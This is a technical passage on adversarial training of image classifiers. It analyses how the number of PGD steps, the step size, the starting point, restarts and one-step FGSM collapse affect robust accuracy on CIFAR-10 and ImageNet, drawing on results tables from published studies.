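Gowal and colleagues measured run-to-run variation only for the ten-step baseline, which they trained ten times. Its robust accuracy varied by ±0.23 points, or ±0.25 with extra data. For each of the other settings, they trained two networks and reported the one that did better on a separate validation set. If ±0.23 is a standard deviation, choosing the better of two runs adds at most about 0.13 points on average, which could account for a quarter of the 0.51-point gain from ten steps to sixteen. The remaining 0.38 points is about one and a half times the run-to-run variation, which would be weak evidence on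 its own. But the gain was nearly the same in the sweep with extra data, so a small real improvement is likely.

Increasing the number of steps from two to four gained 0.16 points in the sweep without extra data, which is within the noise, but 1.56 points in the sweep with extra data, about six times the spread.

More steps may also reduce accuracy on unaltered images. With extra data, that accuracy falls with each increase from two steps to sixteen, by 1.6 points in total. Without extra data, accuracy varies by ±1.20 points across the ten-step runs, which is too much to establish a trend.

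### The sweep also changes how far the attack can travel

This sweep sets the step size to max(1.25ε/K, 0.007), so changing the number of steps can also change the step size and the total travel. Total travel is 10/255 for one, two and four steps, then rises to about 14/255 for eight, 18/255 for ten and 29/255 for 16. By the reach rule, 62.5% of pixels can get from a random start to the correct edge with four steps, 89% with eight and all of them with ten or more. The average distance left to that edge falls from 14% of the budget with four steps to about 1% with eight.

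The 2.14-point gain from four steps to eight could therefore come from extra reach, extra steps or both. Reach alone can have an effect of this size, as the three-point gain in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's two-step experiments showed.

Two comparisons in the table hold reach constant. Two and four steps have the same total travel, and ten and sixteen steps can both carry every pixel across the box. Without extra data, going from two steps to four gives no clear gain, and going from ten to sixteen adds about half a point. Most of the improvement between two steps and ten comes where reach also increases.

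### Comparisons with nearly equal travel

It is fairer to compare step counts by reducing the step size as the number of steps grows, so that the attack can travel about the same total distance. Any gain then comes from recalculating the gradient more often and searching more finely.

Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, compared seven steps with two on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. They trained one network with the original recipe of seven steps of 2/255, a total travel of 14/255, and another with two steps of 8/255, a total of 16/255. Both attacks used random starts.

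| Test | Trained with 7 steps of 2/255 | Trained with 2 steps of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| 2 steps of 8/255 | 53.0% | 53.2% |
| 7 steps of 2/255 | 51.2% | 50.5% |
| 20 steps of 2/255 | 47.6% | 46.7% |
| 100 steps of 2/255 | 47.2% | 46.2% |

The two-step attack is weaker than the seven-step attack, leaving the seven-step network with 53.0% accuracy rather than 51.2%. Yet training with two steps instead of seven lowered robust accuracy under the 100-step test by only one point and, by the K + 1 rule, needed only three eighths of the computation.

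Wang and Zhang concluded that a stronger training attack may not give a more robust network, and went on to study whether robustness depends on keeping the gradients at the pixels small. But in their table, the seven-step network leads under all three of the stronger PGD tests, and its lead grows with the number of test steps, so the extra training steps probably helped a little. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because there was only one training run of each kind, and AutoAttack might have shown a wider gap.

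The result also helps to interpret the longer sweep. Gowal and colleagues' two-step network was 3.05 points behind their ten-step one, while Wang and Zhang's was only one point behind their seven-step one. The networks and tests differ, but so does the reach of the two-step attacks, which was 62.5% for Gowal and colleagues and 100% for Wang and Zhang. Someone limited to two steps can avoid part of the loss by making them long enough.

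### ImageNet at a larger budget

The plateau comes later on harder problems. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained ResNet-152 networks on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 value. Their attack was targeted, pushing the network toward one wrong class picked at random from the thousand available. It started at the unaltered image one time in five and at a random point otherwise. They tested the networks with 2,000 steps of the same kind of attack.

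The networks in the next table trained only on attacked images. The number of steps mattered much more for networks whose training batches also included unaltered images.

| Training steps | Step size | Total travel | Unaltered images | 100-step test | 2,000-step test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4/255 | 20/255 | 67.0% | 40.7% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 2/255 | 20/255 | 66.0% | 41.1% | 36.8% |
| 20 | 1/255 | 20/255 | 62.5% | 41.8% | 38.2% |
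| 30 | 1/255 | 30/255 | 62.3% | 41.7% | 39.2% |

The first three rows have the same total travel, so the rise from 35.9% to 38.2% comes from using more and finer steps. Going from five steps to ten gained 0.9 points, and going from ten to twenty gained 1.4, so the gains don't level off at around ten steps here as they do on CIFAR-10. Going from twenty to thirty added another point, but it also increased the share of randomly started pixels that can reach the correct edge from 62.5% to 94%, which may explain some of that gain.

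Xie and Yuille also trained versions of these networks in which batch normalisation worked differently for the last ten epochs. This layer normally rescales a network's internal values using statistics from each training batch, but here it used stored averages, as it does at test time. Robust accuracy again rose with the number of steps, from 37.8% with 5 steps to 39.2% with 10, 40.0% with 20 and 42.2% with 30, so the trend is less likely to be an accident of individual training runs.

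Going from five steps to twenty takes about 3.5 times as much computation. It raises robustness by 2.3 points but lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 4.5 points, and most of that loss comes between ten steps and twenty.

A short test would have hidden the benefit of training with more steps. Against an attack of ten steps of 1/255, the network trained with five steps scored 54.0% and the one trained with thirty scored 52.5%. Ten steps can move a pixel by at most 10/255, so this test is weak evidence of robustness at the full budget of 16/255. Raising the number of test steps from 100 to 2,000 still lowered accuracy by 4.8 points for the five-step network, but by only 2.5 points for the thirty-step one.

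The larger budget probably explains much of the difference from CIFAR-10. The loss has more room to curve in a wider box, so the gradient at one point is a poorer guide to the rest of the box. Targeting may also slow the attack, since it has to reach one particular class, which could be very unlike the true one. The experiments don't separate the effect of the budget from that of targeting.

### Going beyond ten steps

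In other experiments on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, ten steps also gave most of the benefit. Jia and colleagues varied the number of steps in ordinary PGD training of a ResNet-18 and found that using more than ten slightly increased robustness and slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered images. They also compared ten and fifteen steps in adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a method that perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training.

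| AWP training steps | Unaltered images | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.72% | 54.28% | 49.44% |
| 15 | 80.13% | 55.13% | 49.62% |

The extra steps raised robust accuracy by 0.85 points under PGD-50 but only 0.18 under AutoAttack, so they seem to have helped mostly against attacks like the one used in training. Choosing the number of steps by PGD accuracy alone may therefore add computation for robustness that doesn't show up under a more varied attack.

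A more recent sweep shows a much larger effect. In *TAET*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Their method trains on unaltered images for 40 epochs and then on attacked ones for 60, with a loss that gives extra weight to classes the network handles badly.

| Steps | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
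|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78.86% | 22.70% | 19.77% | 54 |
| 10 | 74.25% | 35.11% | 31.17% | 85 |
| 20 | 73.27% | 36.62% | 31.36% | |
| 30 | 73.24% | 37.55% | 33.17% | 208 |
| 40 | 73.89% | 36.43% | 32.20% | 270 |

Going from five steps to ten raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.4 points, but much of that gain may have come from five steps being too few to reach the edge of the 8/255 budget. The paper's general settings give a step size of 2/255. However, the ten-step row has the same accuracies as the 1/255 row in a separate table on step size, which suggests that the sweep over steps used 1/255. The attack starts almost exactly at the unaltered image, so five steps of that size could move a pixel only about 5/255, while ten are enough to reach the edge. If so, the five-step network trained against much smaller perturbations than intended, which would also explain its higher accuracy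 on unaltered images.

The rows from ten steps upwards don't have this problem. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 2.0 points between ten and thirty steps, then fell by one point at forty. The rise is larger than the half-point gain that Gowal and colleagues found between ten and sixteen steps, so extra steps may help more when some classes are rare. The irregular pattern could also be noise, since the table includes no repeated runs.

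The timings closely fit a fixed 23 seconds per epoch plus 6.2 seconds for each step, so thirty steps take about 2.4 times as long as ten. Wang, Guo and colleagues recommend ten steps as a practical compromise.

### How much the step count matters next to other choices

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks with 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 attack steps. They also varied the network size, training loss, activation function, and use of synthetic images and weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights for the final model. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts accuracy under AutoAttack from these choices.

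The most useful predictors were synthetic data, the training loss and the size of the network. The number of steps was also an input to the statistical model but ranked below these three. This ranking depends on the values that the networks covered, and it doesn't measure how many points a particular change in steps would bring. But it suggests that someone with a working multi-step recipe is more likely to get a large improvement by changing something other than the number of steps.

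A controlled comparison by Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, gives a rough estimate of how much using many steps still helps. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with more than twenty methods, using three random seeds for each.

| Method | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 s |
| NuAT (one step) | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 s |
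| LIET (one step) | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 s |
| FGSM from a random start (one step) | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 s |

NuAT and LIET add safeguards to one-step training. NuAT penalises inconsistent predictions around each image, and LIET removes label information during training to prevent collapse. Multi-step PGD was only about half a point ahead of them but took well over twice as long. Without such safeguards, one-step training was several points worse and varied widely between seeds. Multi-step PGD is reliable with a standard attack and no extra loss terms, and that simplicity may matter more than its half-point lead.

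### Small budgets need fewer steps

An attack with a smaller budget usually needs fewer gradient calculations, because the loss has less room to curve within a small box. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses three to five steps, instead of the usual ten, for a form of adversarial training with very small budgets. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 100 epochs of this training took 2.14 hours, compared with 3.10 hours for ordinary adversarial training.

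This saving of about 30% is smaller than the K + 1 rule predicts. Going from ten steps to five should cut the computation by 45%, and going to three by 64%. Loading images and other work that doesn't depend on the number of steps probably account for some of the difference.

The step size also has to change with the budget. At 16/255, a ten-step attack needs longer steps to cover the larger range of perturbations, but longer steps make the search coarser, so a larger budget is a reason to try more steps.

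### Finding the plateau on a new problem

The frozen-checkpoint test for the step size also works for the number of steps. The trainer runs the attack for at least 100 steps and records the average loss and the share of misclassified images after each step. The point where both measures level off shows how many steps the attack needs on that network.

Both curves are necessary because the average loss can look settled while individual images are still changing. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares networks trained at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 under the same 20-step attack with a budget of 0.1. Their average loss curves looked similar, but the timing of failures differed. On the network trained at 0.1, some images failed early and others lasted many steps, while on the network trained at 0.2, many survived the whole attack.

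In Wang and Zhang's comparison, the CIFAR-10 network trained with a seven-step attack scored 51.2% after 7 test steps, 47.6% after 20 and 47.2% after 100, so the attack levelled off somewhere between 7 and 20 steps. Xie and Yuille's ImageNet network, trained with a thirty-step attack, scored 41.7% after 100 test steps, 39.6% after 500 and 39.2% after 2,000. On that problem, training with enough steps to reach the plateau would take too much compute to be practical.

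If accuracy is still falling at the current number of attack steps, that is a reason to try training with more, but it doesn't predict how much the trained network will improve. Increasing the attack from 7 to 20 steps lowered the accuracy of Wang and Zhang's network by a further 3.6 points. When Gowal and colleagues increased their training attack from 8 steps to 16, robust accuracy rose by only 1.3 points.

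## Choosing the starting point and deciding whether to restart

Changing where the attack starts adds almost no computation, while each restart adds another full run of the attack. In one-step training, the starting point can determine whether the network becomes robust at all, but with ten steps it matters little. Restarting within a batch is harder to justify because every epoch already gives each image a new random start.

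### Three starts for a single step

Wong and colleagues compared three starting points for one-step training on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 for 30 epochs, with the budget and step size both set to 8/255, and tested it with PGD-50-10. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

| Starting point | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image (δ = 0) | 85.18% | 0.00% |
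| Change left over from the previous batch | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Uniform random point in the box | 85.32% | 44.01% |

Training from the unaltered image ended in catastrophic overfitting. This failure can't be detected from accuracy on unaltered images, which is almost the same in all three cases. Stopping just before the collapse kept 38.86% robust accuracy, but only 71.14% accuracy on unaltered images.

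The idea of changing the starting point came from Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training, which trains on each batch several times in a row and never resets δ. The attack on each new batch therefore starts from changes computed for different images. Wong and colleagues saw no reason for these to be good starting points, and guessed that any non-zero start might work. In the table, the left-over changes did almost as well as random ones, which supports their guess.

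FGSM-RS takes one sign step of 1.25ε from a uniform random start and clips the result. Lengthening the step to 1.25ε raised robust accuracy to 46.06%, but a step of 2ε made it collapse again. Seven-step PGD with a similar fast training schedule reached 50.69%.

A network trained on such a weak attack might only look robust, so Wong and colleagues also trained small MNIST networks whose robustness a solver could calculate exactly. At a budget of 0.1, the exact robust accuracy was 96.8% for one-step training and 96.7% for 40-step PGD training. Exact calculation took too long at the training budget of 0.3, where PGD tests gave 88.77% and 89.90%, respectively.

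### Varied examples or shorter changes

Wong and colleagues think a random start helps because it makes the training examples more varied. FGSM from the unaltered image changes every pixel by exactly ε, so the network is trained only on corners of the box and may learn to resist changes of that size but not smaller ones. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, more of the pixel changes fell between the centre and the edge of the box than on a robust network, where most were near the edge.

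They also compared FGSM-RS with an older method, R+FGSM, which starts at a random corner of a box half the size and takes a step of ε/2, so each pixel changes by −ε, 0 or ε. On MNIST, R+FGSM averaged 34.58% robust accuracy over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 36 points, because some runs worked and others failed. A uniform start with the same step raised the average to 72.92%. A uniform start with a step of ε raised it to 86.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

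Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, reject this explanation. They argue that a random start helps because it makes the total change shorter. Their Lemma 1 gives an upper bound on the average length of the change in FGSM-RS, for step sizes α from 0 to 2ε:

average of ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · √( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 )

Here d is the number of pixel values and ‖δ‖₂ is the straight-line length of the change. The second square root is the root-mean-square (RMS) change of a single pixel. The proof assumes that the sign of the gradient is unrelated to the pixel's starting value. If the gradient is positive, a pixel that starts at δ₀ ends at min(ε, δ₀ + α), and averaging the square of this over all starting values gives the expression under the second square root.

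At α = 1.25ε, FGSM-RS makes a root-mean-square change about 11% smaller than plain FGSM does, even though its step is 25% longer. After the step, 62.5% of pixels are at the edge of the budget, where the squared change is ε². The other 37.5% are spread evenly between 0.25ε and ε, with an average squared change of 0.4375ε². The average over all pixels is 0.789ε², which gives a root-mean-square change of 0.888ε. With a budget of 8/255, that is about 7.1/255, while plain FGSM changes every pixel by the full 8/255.

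Length matters because FGSM treats the loss as linear. For a smooth loss, the error of that approximation grows roughly with the square of the length, and that square is 21% lower for FGSM-RS than for FGSM. ReLU networks aren't smooth, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the error directly. They started with changes of ±ε in every pixel and set more and more of the entries to zero. The linear approximation became more accurate as the change got shorter, even though its largest entry was still ε.

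They also tested the two explanations by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, using five seeds for each setting. In one experiment, they ran ten-step PGD and moved its final point to a corner of the box before each weight update, so every change was exactly −ε or ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64% ± 0.23, compared with 50.48% ± 0.20 for ordinary PGD. Training only on corners therefore doesn't cause the collapse by itself. The experiment doesn't show whether interior points help when the attack has only one step to find a good corner.

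The other experiment removed the randomness and shortened the step.

| One-step training attack, with early stopping | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM from the unaltered image, α = 8/255 | 36.35% ± 1.74 |
| FGSM from the unaltered image, α = 7/255 | 45.35% ± 0.48 |
| FGSM-RS, α = 10/255 | 45.60% ± 0.19 |

A step of 7/255 from the unaltered image changes each pixel by exactly +7/255 or −7/255, so its examples are no more varied than those of plain FGSM. Training with this step still did as well as FGSM-RS, within the variation between seeds. All three settings used early stopping, so the table compares the robustness each reached before any collapse and doesn't show that the shorter step prevents collapse.

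### Where the length explanation holds and where it fails

Lemma 1 also lets us compare the other one-step attacks, including the one that starts from the previous batch's perturbation. With a step of exactly ε, a pixel's perturbation at −ε or ε either stays there or returns to 0, and one at 0 moves to −ε or ε. If the first batch starts from zero, every pixel's perturbation is therefore always −ε, 0 or ε, apart from small effects of clipping to valid pixel values. Wong and colleagues blame this same set of values for the failure of R+FGSM, but the network trained with carried-over starts reached 42.37%.

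If the old changes are unrelated to the new gradients, about a third of the pixels are at 0 after each step. The RMS change is then √(2/3) · ε, or about 0.82ε, the value Lemma 1 gives for a random start with the same step. The next table repeats this calculation for nine of the one-step training runs that Wong and colleagues report, ignoring the clip to valid pixel values.

| Dataset | Start | Step | RMS change | Robust accuracy |
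|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unaltered image | ε | 1.00ε | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Previous batch | ε | 0.82ε | 42.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform random | ε | 0.82ε | 44.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform random | 1.25ε | 0.89ε | 46.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform random | 2ε | 1.00ε | 0.00% |
| MNIST | Corner of half-size box | ε/2 | 0.71ε | 34.58% ± 36.06 |
| MNIST | Corner of half-size box | ε | 0.79ε | 26.53% ± 32.48 |
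| MNIST | Uniform random | ε/2 | 0.66ε | 72.92% ± 10.40 |
| MNIST | Uniform random | ε | 0.82ε | 86.21% ± 0.75 |

The CIFAR-10 results fit the length explanation well, since training collapsed with the two attacks that made full-length changes and not with the three that made shorter ones. The MNIST results don't fit it, and variety explains them better. On MNIST, the attack with the longest changes gave the best and most consistent networks, and both attacks with a uniform start beat both attacks that started at corners.

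*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence against the length explanation. Its method, N-FGSM, adds uniform noise of up to 2ε to each pixel, takes a step of ε and doesn't clip the result back into the box. By the same calculation, its RMS change is √(4/3 + 1) · ε, or about 1.53ε. That is over 50% larger than plain FGSM's, but N-FGSM avoids the collapse even at large budgets.

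De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation, meaning random variation added to the training images, and centre the attack on the noisy image. They found that clipping around the original image removes part of the attack step and so lowers robust accuracy, especially when the noise is strong. Clipping also shortens the step in FGSM-RS, from a nominal 10/255 to an average of 6.9/255 per pixel in the direction of the gradient.

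In plots made at the end of training, the loss around images was badly distorted for FGSM and FGSM-RS but not for N-FGSM. Strong noise may therefore work by making the network's loss smoother, so that a single step is accurate over a longer distance.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing*, also explain the random start through smoothness. In optimisation theory, a smoother function allows longer steps, and averaging a function over random shifts of its input makes it smoother. They see FGSM-RS as a rough version of this averaging, with one random shift per image. During training, they measured less curvature in the loss at randomly shifted images than at the originals. They argue that their account includes the length explanation, because a nearly linear loss is also smooth. But the attack draws only one random point per image, so it follows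 the gradient of the actual loss at that point rather than the gradient of the smoother average.

The starting noise doesn't have to be new each time. In *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave each CIFAR-10 image one noise pattern and kept it throughout training. Robust accuracy was 45.2%, compared with 45.4% for fresh noise. This doesn't rule out the variety explanation, because the fixed patterns still contain values from the whole range between −ε and ε.

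New randomness can still make training more stable. Li and colleagues also tried setting some of an image's pixels to zero before computing the gradient. Zeroing 30% of the pixels gave 48.5% robust accuracy when the pixels were randomly chosen again each time, but training collapsed when the choice was fixed for each image. With a fixed choice, zeroing 40% of the pixels prevented the collapse and gave 47.2% robust accuracy.

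No single explanation fits all of these experiments, but they are consistent with the broader idea that one-step training works as long as the loss stays close to linear over the distance the step covers. A shorter change reduces that distance, and noise during training seems to keep the loss smoother.

### A random start is not a reliable safeguard

Results with FGSM-RS vary a lot between runs and set-ups. Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ten times with the recommended step size of 10/255. The best run reached 46.30% robust accuracy, but the average was 42.11% because many runs failed.

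Longer training adds to the risk. Li and colleagues trained FGSM-RS for 110 epochs and still had 45.4% at the end. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used the same number of epochs and learning-rate schedule with a slightly different ResNet-18, but its network collapsed around epoch 74.

On ImageNet, a random start even made things worse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-50 at three budgets.

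| Budget | FGSM from the unaltered image | FGSM-RS |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| 4/255 | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| 6/255 | 20.6% | 0.1% |

They didn't repeat these runs with other seeds because of the compute required. FGSM-RS also normally takes a longer step than plain FGSM, so the random start may not be the only cause. But the results are a good reason not to assume a recipe tuned on CIFAR-10 will be safer on another dataset.

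### The start matters less with more steps

A multi-step attack has time to move away from its starting point. If a pixel's gradient keeps the same sign throughout, the pixel's final value depends on its start only if it hasn't reached the edge of the box. By the reach rule, half the pixels haven't reached the edge after one step of ε, and one in eight haven't after seven steps of 2/255. After ten steps of 2/255, all of them have, so a random start and a start at the unaltered image would end at the same corner.

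On real networks the gradient signs change, and different starts lead to different points. But Mądry and colleagues measured similar losses at those points, so almost any start produces a similarly strong example for the weight update.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion started all their multi-step training attacks at the unaltered image because a random start did not improve results on CIFAR-10 or SVHN. In their two-step experiments, the random start did three points worse when the steps were too short to cross the box, and about the same when they were long enough.

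The choice of starting point depends mostly on how far the attack can move. With two or three short steps, the unaltered image is the better starting point. With ten steps of 2/255 at a budget of 8/255, both the unaltered image and a random start are fine. The random start then has one small advantage, because a misleading gradient at the unaltered image can't send every attack in the same wrong direction.

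### Reusing changes from earlier epochs

A starting perturbation carried over from the previous batch is unrelated to the new images. Jia and colleagues instead stored the perturbation for each training image and started from it when that image came up in the next epoch. Each epoch's single step then continues the earlier attack, so over several epochs the attack resembles multi-step PGD, except that the network's weights change between steps.

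They compared this with two other carried-over starts, one from the previous batch, as Wong and colleagues did, and one from a running total of the gradient signs from all earlier epochs. They also added a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss that penalises differences between the network's predictions at the start and the end of the attack. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack after 110 epochs on CIFAR-10.

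| Start for the single step | Without the regulariser | With the regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0.00% | 46.80% |
| Previous batch | 42.08% | 47.17% |
| Same image, previous epoch | 42.84% | 46.83% |
| Same image, all earlier epochs | 43.26% | 49.00% |

Without the regulariser, the random start collapsed but the three carried-over starts did not. Adding the regulariser stopped the random start from collapsing, and the first three rows are within 0.4 points of each other. The regulariser therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but it also increased training time from 51 to 73 minutes.

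Only the start based on all earlier epochs did clearly better, and it matched the 48.93% of ordinary multi-step PGD training. But under the published formulas, this method computes the same starts as the previous-epoch method. At each epoch, it multiplies the running total by 0.3, adds the newest gradient sign (+1 or −1) and uses only the sign of the result. The old signs contribute at most 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + …, or about 0.43, so they can never outweigh the newest one. The 2.2-point gap between the two methods must therefore come from variation between runs or from a detail of the code that is missing from the formulas.

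The paper also gives a proof that carried-over starts lead to shorter changes than random starts do. The proof assumes that the new step moves the image a straight-line distance of at most ε. But a sign step of size ε can move each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image by ε, for a straight-line distance of about 55ε, so the proof doesn't apply to the attack the paper uses.

Storing the changes for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images takes only about 0.6 gigabytes at four bytes per value. For ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images at 224 by 224 pixels, it would take about 770 gigabytes. Jia and colleagues therefore used only the previous-batch start on ImageNet. With the regulariser, it reached 34.93% accuracy under PGD-50 at a budget of 4/255, compared with 32.66% for FGSM-RS. At 8/255 it reached 14.33%, while FGSM-RS fell to zero.

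### Computing a better start

Backward smoothing, the method of Chen and colleagues, spends an extra gradient computation on finding a start. Two random points in the box usually produce very similar outputs from the network, so a random start explores less than it seems to. Backward smoothing chooses a random change in the output first and then looks for an input that produces it:

1. Run the network on the unaltered image and add random noise to its output scores.
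2. Take one gradient step on the pixels, within the budget, to bring the network's output closer to those noisy scores.
3. Use the resulting point as the start for one ordinary attack step.

The method trains with TRADES, a loss that combines accuracy on unaltered images with a penalty for predictions that change within the box. The method computes two gradients per image, so the fairest comparison is with a two-step attack. Chen and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks with 100 steps of PGD.

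| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, one step from a random start | 46.98% | 21.33% | 126 |
| TRADES, two steps from a random start | 48.78% | 25.47% | 164 |
| Backward smoothing | 52.50% | 30.50% | 164 |
| TRADES, ten steps | 52.74% | 29.41% | 482 |

With the same training time, backward smoothing scored 3.7 points higher than the two-step attack on CIFAR-10 and 5 points higher on CIFAR-100. It also matched ten-step training in about a third of the time. On a larger network tested with AutoAttack, it kept most of its gain over two-step training but no longer matched ten-step training, scoring 51.13% compared with 48.20% for two-step TRADES and 53.08% for ten-step TRADES.

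Part of the benefit may come from the loss. Two-step training with the ordinary loss scored 49.91% on CIFAR-10, higher than two-step TRADES, so the gain from the starting point looks larger in the table than it would against the best two-step baseline. Backward smoothing is still a reasonable option for someone who already trains with TRADES and can run only two gradient computations.

### The argument against restarting during training

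Mądry and colleagues argue against restarts within a batch because each image gets a new start in the next epoch. With a single run per batch, each image gets 200 starts over 200 epochs. They don't compare training runs with and without restarts.

If each epoch uses one new start, the network trains on the example the attack reaches from that start, so training lowers the average loss over starts. Several restarts let it train only on the example with the highest loss for the current weights, which is closer to the maximum that adversarial training is meant to lower. The difference is small if nearly all starts reach about the same loss.

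In Mądry and colleagues' experiment with 100,000 random starts per image, the final losses were tightly grouped. If that many starts don't produce a much higher loss, two or five starts in a training batch won't either. However, the published histograms cover only a handful of images, and the start could matter more on others.

Their own tests of the finished MNIST network suggest that there are. In the table, one run means no restart.

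| Steps per run | Runs | Total steps per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Running the 40-step attack 20 times instead of once raised the share of misclassified images from 6.8% to 9.6%, so on almost 3% of the test images the first start failed and a later one succeeded. This can happen even when the losses from different starts are close together, because an image near the decision boundary needs only a slightly higher loss to be misclassified.

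The argument for single runs in training still holds. Suppose that 5% of starts succeed on a particular image. A single test run will probably miss the weakness, while 20 runs will find it with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. But over 200 epochs of training with one start each, the attack would succeed about ten times if the success rate stayed the same. A second run in every batch would roughly double that number and nearly double the computation. Training for twice as many epochs would do the same and also give the network more weight updates, although long adversarial training can lead to robust overfitting.

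Restarts lower accuracy even less on some other networks. Wong and colleagues tested ImageNet networks with one run and with ten runs of 50-step PGD. For their one-step network, the extra runs lowered accuracy only from 43.46% to 43.43% at a budget of 2/255, and from 30.28% to 30.18% at 4/255. Some networks they trained with a shortened version of the free method lost up to 1.1 points, so the effect depends on how the network was trained as well as the dataset.

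### Restarts or more steps at the same cost

R runs of K steps need as many gradient computations as one run of RK steps. The MNIST table doesn't include two attacks with equal compute, since matching 20 runs of 40 steps would take a single run of 800. In that table, the smaller increase in compute lowered accuracy more per added step. Going from 40 steps to 100 in a single run lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for 60 additional steps, while adding 19 runs of 40 steps lowered it by 2.8 points for 760 additional steps.

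Restarts are especially wasteful when each run is too short to cross the allowed perturbation range. For example, suppose the loss is linear and depends equally on all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255. After five steps from a random start, pixel values are still 1.125/255 short of the correct edge on average, and the attack has achieved 86% of the possible rise in loss. A single run of ten steps, the same total as two runs of five, achieves all of it.

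Two runs of five steps are barely better than one. The shortfall of a single pixel varies widely with its start, but the average over thousands of pixels is nearly the same in every run, with a standard deviation of about 0.03/255. The better of two runs therefore beats a typical run by about 0.02/255 on average, which closes less than 2% of the gap. Runs differ more on real networks, which depend on some pixels much more than others, but restarting still doesn't make up for taking too few steps or steps that are too short.

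Once a run has levelled off, further steps may only move the attack back and forth between the same points, while a new start can find a different maximum. Restarts can also run in parallel on hardware with spare memory, whereas the steps within a run must be done in order.

For training with ten steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, neither a second run nor ten more steps seems worth the extra computation. Either would increase the number of passes from 11 to 21, and Gowal and colleagues gained only about half a point by going from ten steps to sixteen.

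Someone with a different dataset or more compute can test whether restarts help before training with them. On a frozen checkpoint from late in training, they can run the training attack from ten random starts on a few hundred training images, and compare the average loss of a single run with the average of each image's highest loss over the ten runs. The difference measures how much stronger ten runs would make the training attack on that network. They can also try a single run with ten times as many steps, which uses the same compute as the ten runs. If neither raises the loss by much, one run of the current length is enough.

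## Recognising and preventing collapse with one or two steps

By the K + 1 rule, one-step training needs less than a fifth of the computation of ten-step training, but it risks catastrophic overfitting. This often happens within a single epoch and makes the accuracy figures from the training loop look better than before.

### How the collapse happens

A single step finds a high loss only if the gradient points in roughly the same direction across the box, as it usually does early in training. Each weight update then lowers the loss at the point the step reached, either by lowering it across the whole box, which makes the network more robust, or by bending the loss surface so that it dips at that point and stays high elsewhere. Once the surface has bent far enough, the step keeps landing in the dip. The attacked images are then easy to classify, and training on them doesn't reduce the high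 loss nearby.

The two-pixel image from earlier can illustrate this. Its loss was L = 1 + 0.05a − 0.01(b + 4)², with a budget of 8. Suppose training changes the 0.01 to 0.05, so the loss curves more sharply in b.

| Point (a, b) | How an attack gets there | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Unaltered image | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| (8, −8) | One step of 8 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| (4, −4) | One step of 4 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
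| (8, −4) | Highest loss in the box | 1.40 | 1.40 |

FGSM training computes only the losses in the first two rows. Both fall by 0.64, but the highest loss in the box stays the same. A step of 4 stops at the peak in b, where the extra curvature has no effect, so training with the shorter step couldn't lower its loss by bending the surface this way.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure the bending with the gradient cosine described earlier, which they call gradient alignment:

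average over (x, y) and η of cos( ∇L(θ, x, y), ∇L(θ, x + η, y) )

Here η is a random point in the box, and the gradients are with respect to the pixels. When the value is near 0, the signs of the gradient at the image are a poor guide for a long step.

They tracked a ResNet-18 during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The collapse came around epoch 23.

| Measured on test images | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
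|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so the single step was nearly as strong as the longer attack.

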